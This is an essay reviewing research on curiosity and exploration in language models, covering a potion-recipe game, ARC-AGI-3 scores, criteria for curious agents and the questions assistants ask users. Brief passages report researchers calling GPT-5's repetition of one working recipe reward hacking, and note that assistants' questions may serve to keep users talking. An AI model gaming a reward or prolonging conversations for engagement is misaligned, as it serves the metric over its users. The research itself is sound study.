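A planted solution helps with a task that someone else has set. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, instead let people and models choose their own goals. In their game, a player picks one of six potions and tries to make it by choosing two or four ingredients in the right order. The flask fills only if the recipe is right. After some practice, players have 144 turns to try any potion they like. They then take an unannounced test on all six recipes.

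The researchers compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times. The last column of the table shows how varied the choices were, measured by the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of turns spent on each potion. The entropy is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and 1.79 for a player who chooses all six equally often.

| Player | Correct during free play | Correct on the surprise test | Chose the same potion as on the previous turn | Variety of choices |
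|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept using it. Its median score on the surprise test was 17%, which is what a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. Molinaro and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking, which seems a little harsh. GPT-5 was asked which potion it would like to create in a game "where you create potions", but it was not told to learn all the recipes. If every full flask is worth the same, a player with a reliable recipe only loses by trying others.

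People gave up successes to learn more recipes, although they received no extra payment or course credit for doing so. This is fairly good evidence of curiosity, though some may have been bored or guessed that a test was coming.

Reward-seeking doesn't explain the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually repeated its choice of potion even though it almost never got the recipe right. When the researchers turned the potions into acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game, its success rate during free play rose from 7% to 45%. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of its general abilities. A later model, GPT-5.4, played the original game on a website, as people had. It chose the same potion as before on 84% of turns, often without success, and scored 18% on the surprise test.

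The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spread its choices almost as widely as people did and learned nearly every recipe, though the prompt offered no reward for learning. Its behaviour is about as good evidence of curiosity as people's behaviour is. But it may instead have taken the word "game" as an instruction to master everything. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by offering it a useless recipe, for a potion that the rules say will never come up again.

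Most of the models ran with very little or no step-by-step reasoning. When asked to reason, GPT-5 raised its test score only to 32% and repeated its previous choice even more often.

### Games without instructions

The best evidence that language models can now explore well comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but isn't told what the keys do or how to finish a level. The games use no words or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except for some easy opening levels.

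A player therefore has to explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there. The score also depends on how many moves this takes. For each completed level it is

score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the AI system made and h is the number a typical successful human player needed, with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 scores 1% for that level.

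When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for a newer model in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects.

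Keeping more of a model's earlier reasoning made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored as high as 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between turns. There it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient for longer, because it thought that even an AI system that solved a game would need to explore much more than a person.

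GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. In another setup, where it could write and run programs, it built a separate solver for each new feature of a maze and a program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. This is evidence against the claim that such systems are very far from acting on an unfamiliar world and revising their models of it. The best agents now do both, at least in small, rule-bound worlds, and often with fewer moves than people.

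None of this requires curiosity. *ARC-AGI-3* defines goal-setting as requiring an agent to decide what to target partly from "its own intrinsic drive", but the official prompt supplies a goal: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent has to find out what winning involves, so it has a reason to explore even if it doesn't care how anything works. The scoring also discourages exploration for its own sake. A player who used thirty extra moves to find out what a harmless purple square does would lose points, and the official runs stop an agent that takes more than five times as many moves as a typical person.

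A much simpler program can explore effectively without curiosity. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that needs no training. It keeps a map of the screens it has reached and works systematically through the available actions, without any measure of what would be interesting to know. On an early version of the test, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time. This kind of search uses many moves, so it would do less well under a score based on efficiency.

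People seem to explore somewhat differently from the models. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games, and compared 144 of their successful attempts with records from language agents. Both groups often tested a specific hypothesis, but people explored without one more often than the agents did. The agents recognised 7% to 11% of rules before seeing them in action, compared with 4% for people. One agent compared a game to peg solitaire, and one person mistook an object for a pipe from *Super Mario*.

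The people were also trying to win, and they may have explored without a hypothesis because they had fewer ideas about how the game worked. This is possible even if such exploring looks more like curiosity than testing a hypothesis does. Liu and colleagues list 320 rules that a player needs to finish the games and 34 that a player doesn't. The same games could provide a better test of curiosity if the score didn't count moves, because researchers could then see whether an agent investigates any of the unnecessary rules once it knows how to win.

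### Sampling or investigating?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language agents explore "stochastically" rather than curiously. An agent studying a new material stochastically might generate many ideas, test them in arbitrary order and add the failures to its notes. A curious agent would keep several competing hypotheses, predict what each experiment would show under each of them, run the experiment it expects to learn the most from and update the hypotheses.

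They set out four commitments that a system must meet to count as curious, and suggest a behavioural test for each.

| Commitment | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond to actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and compare it with the result |
| Improve the predictions through interaction | See whether errors on new cases fall more than for an agent that did not get the same observations |
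| Choose actions for what they will teach | Offer actions of similar value for the task and see whether the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops preferring it when its reward for learning is switched off |
| Keep the improvement | Clear the agent's context but not its stored memory, and see whether its predictions remain accurate |

Amayuelas and colleagues require a fifth commitment, choosing what to investigate, only for open-ended curiosity. This is sensible, since many curious scientists work on problems that somebody else chose. Amayuelas and colleagues think that systems such as The AI Scientist, which writes research papers, don't meet this commitment because people still define the problem.

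Their argument that current agents merely sample starts from the fact that a model's weights do not change while people use it. The model is a fixed function that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next word, and only the text changes. Picking words more or less randomly, or trying several answers, doesn't improve the model's picture of the world.

The obvious objection is in-context learning, in which an agent's predictions can improve as its record of observations grows, even though its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this might satisfy the first two commitments. They argue that it doesn't satisfy the third, because the agent's actions still depend on its task and not on where it expects to learn most. They also argue that it doesn't satisfy the fourth, because the improvement disappears once the observations no longer fit in the context.

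Fixed weights alone don't show that a model lacks curiosity. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent also follows a fixed rule for turning its history into an action, and it is curious because that rule favours only gaining knowledge. The fourth commitment is also doubtful as a condition for curiosity. A person with severe amnesia may badly want to know what is in a parcel, even though they will have forgotten by evening. Lasting memory makes curiosity more useful but doesn't seem necessary for it.

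GPT-6 Astra checks its own predictions, which suggests that it meets the first two commitments, and its notes may meet the fourth. The third commitment matters most. The test for it is essentially whether an agent would pull the unknown lever on its last turn, when the information can no longer help with anything else. Success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether current agents would pass, because an informative action in those games usually also helps the player to win.

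Amayuelas and colleagues say that if a system's inner workings can't be inspected and it hasn't taken the tests, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated its curiosity, not that it has none. This claim is weaker than their general verdict that current agents do not explore curiously, and it fits the evidence better.

People can also build a more curious system around an ordinary language model. Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of WorldLLM, which keeps plain-English hypotheses about how its environment behaves and revises them as results come in. It has no outside task, and a reward based on its own prediction errors determines what it tries next. The language model's weights stay fixed. AutoDiscovery prompts a model to report how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and follows up the lines of inquiry that change its beliefs most.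 In these systems, much of what makes the exploration curious comes from the program around the model. People still chose WorldLLM's range of hypotheses and supplied AutoDiscovery's data.

### The questions that models ask

Assistants can also seek information by asking their users questions. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, collected such questions from four public sets of conversations. They separated questions that invite explanation or reflection, such as "Why did this happen?", from those that only help with the task or keep the conversation going, such as "What format should I use?" and "Would you like me to continue?" Between 17% and 28% of the questions invited explanation or reflection. Most of the models were several years old, and one set contained replies written by people playing the assistant, so these figures may not hold for current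 assistants.

The wording of a question is weak evidence of curiosity, and Borah and colleagues say they are describing observable behaviour, not an inner state. A good tutor might ask one of their example questions, "What assumptions are you making?", only to make the student think, without wanting to know the answer. Such a question can have the same effect when an AI system asks it. In a study with 50 participants, people usually preferred a direct answer, but they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking about the topic.

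Questions whose answers cannot improve the reply would be better evidence. Suppose a user asks an assistant to convert a recipe from cups to grams and mentions that it came from a lighthouse keeper. If the assistant regularly asked about details like the lighthouse, which it doesn't need for the task, and asked less once it knew the answer, that would be some evidence of curiosity. Researchers would also have to check that it wasn't asking just to keep the user talking, since many questions in these conversations seem to serve that purpose.
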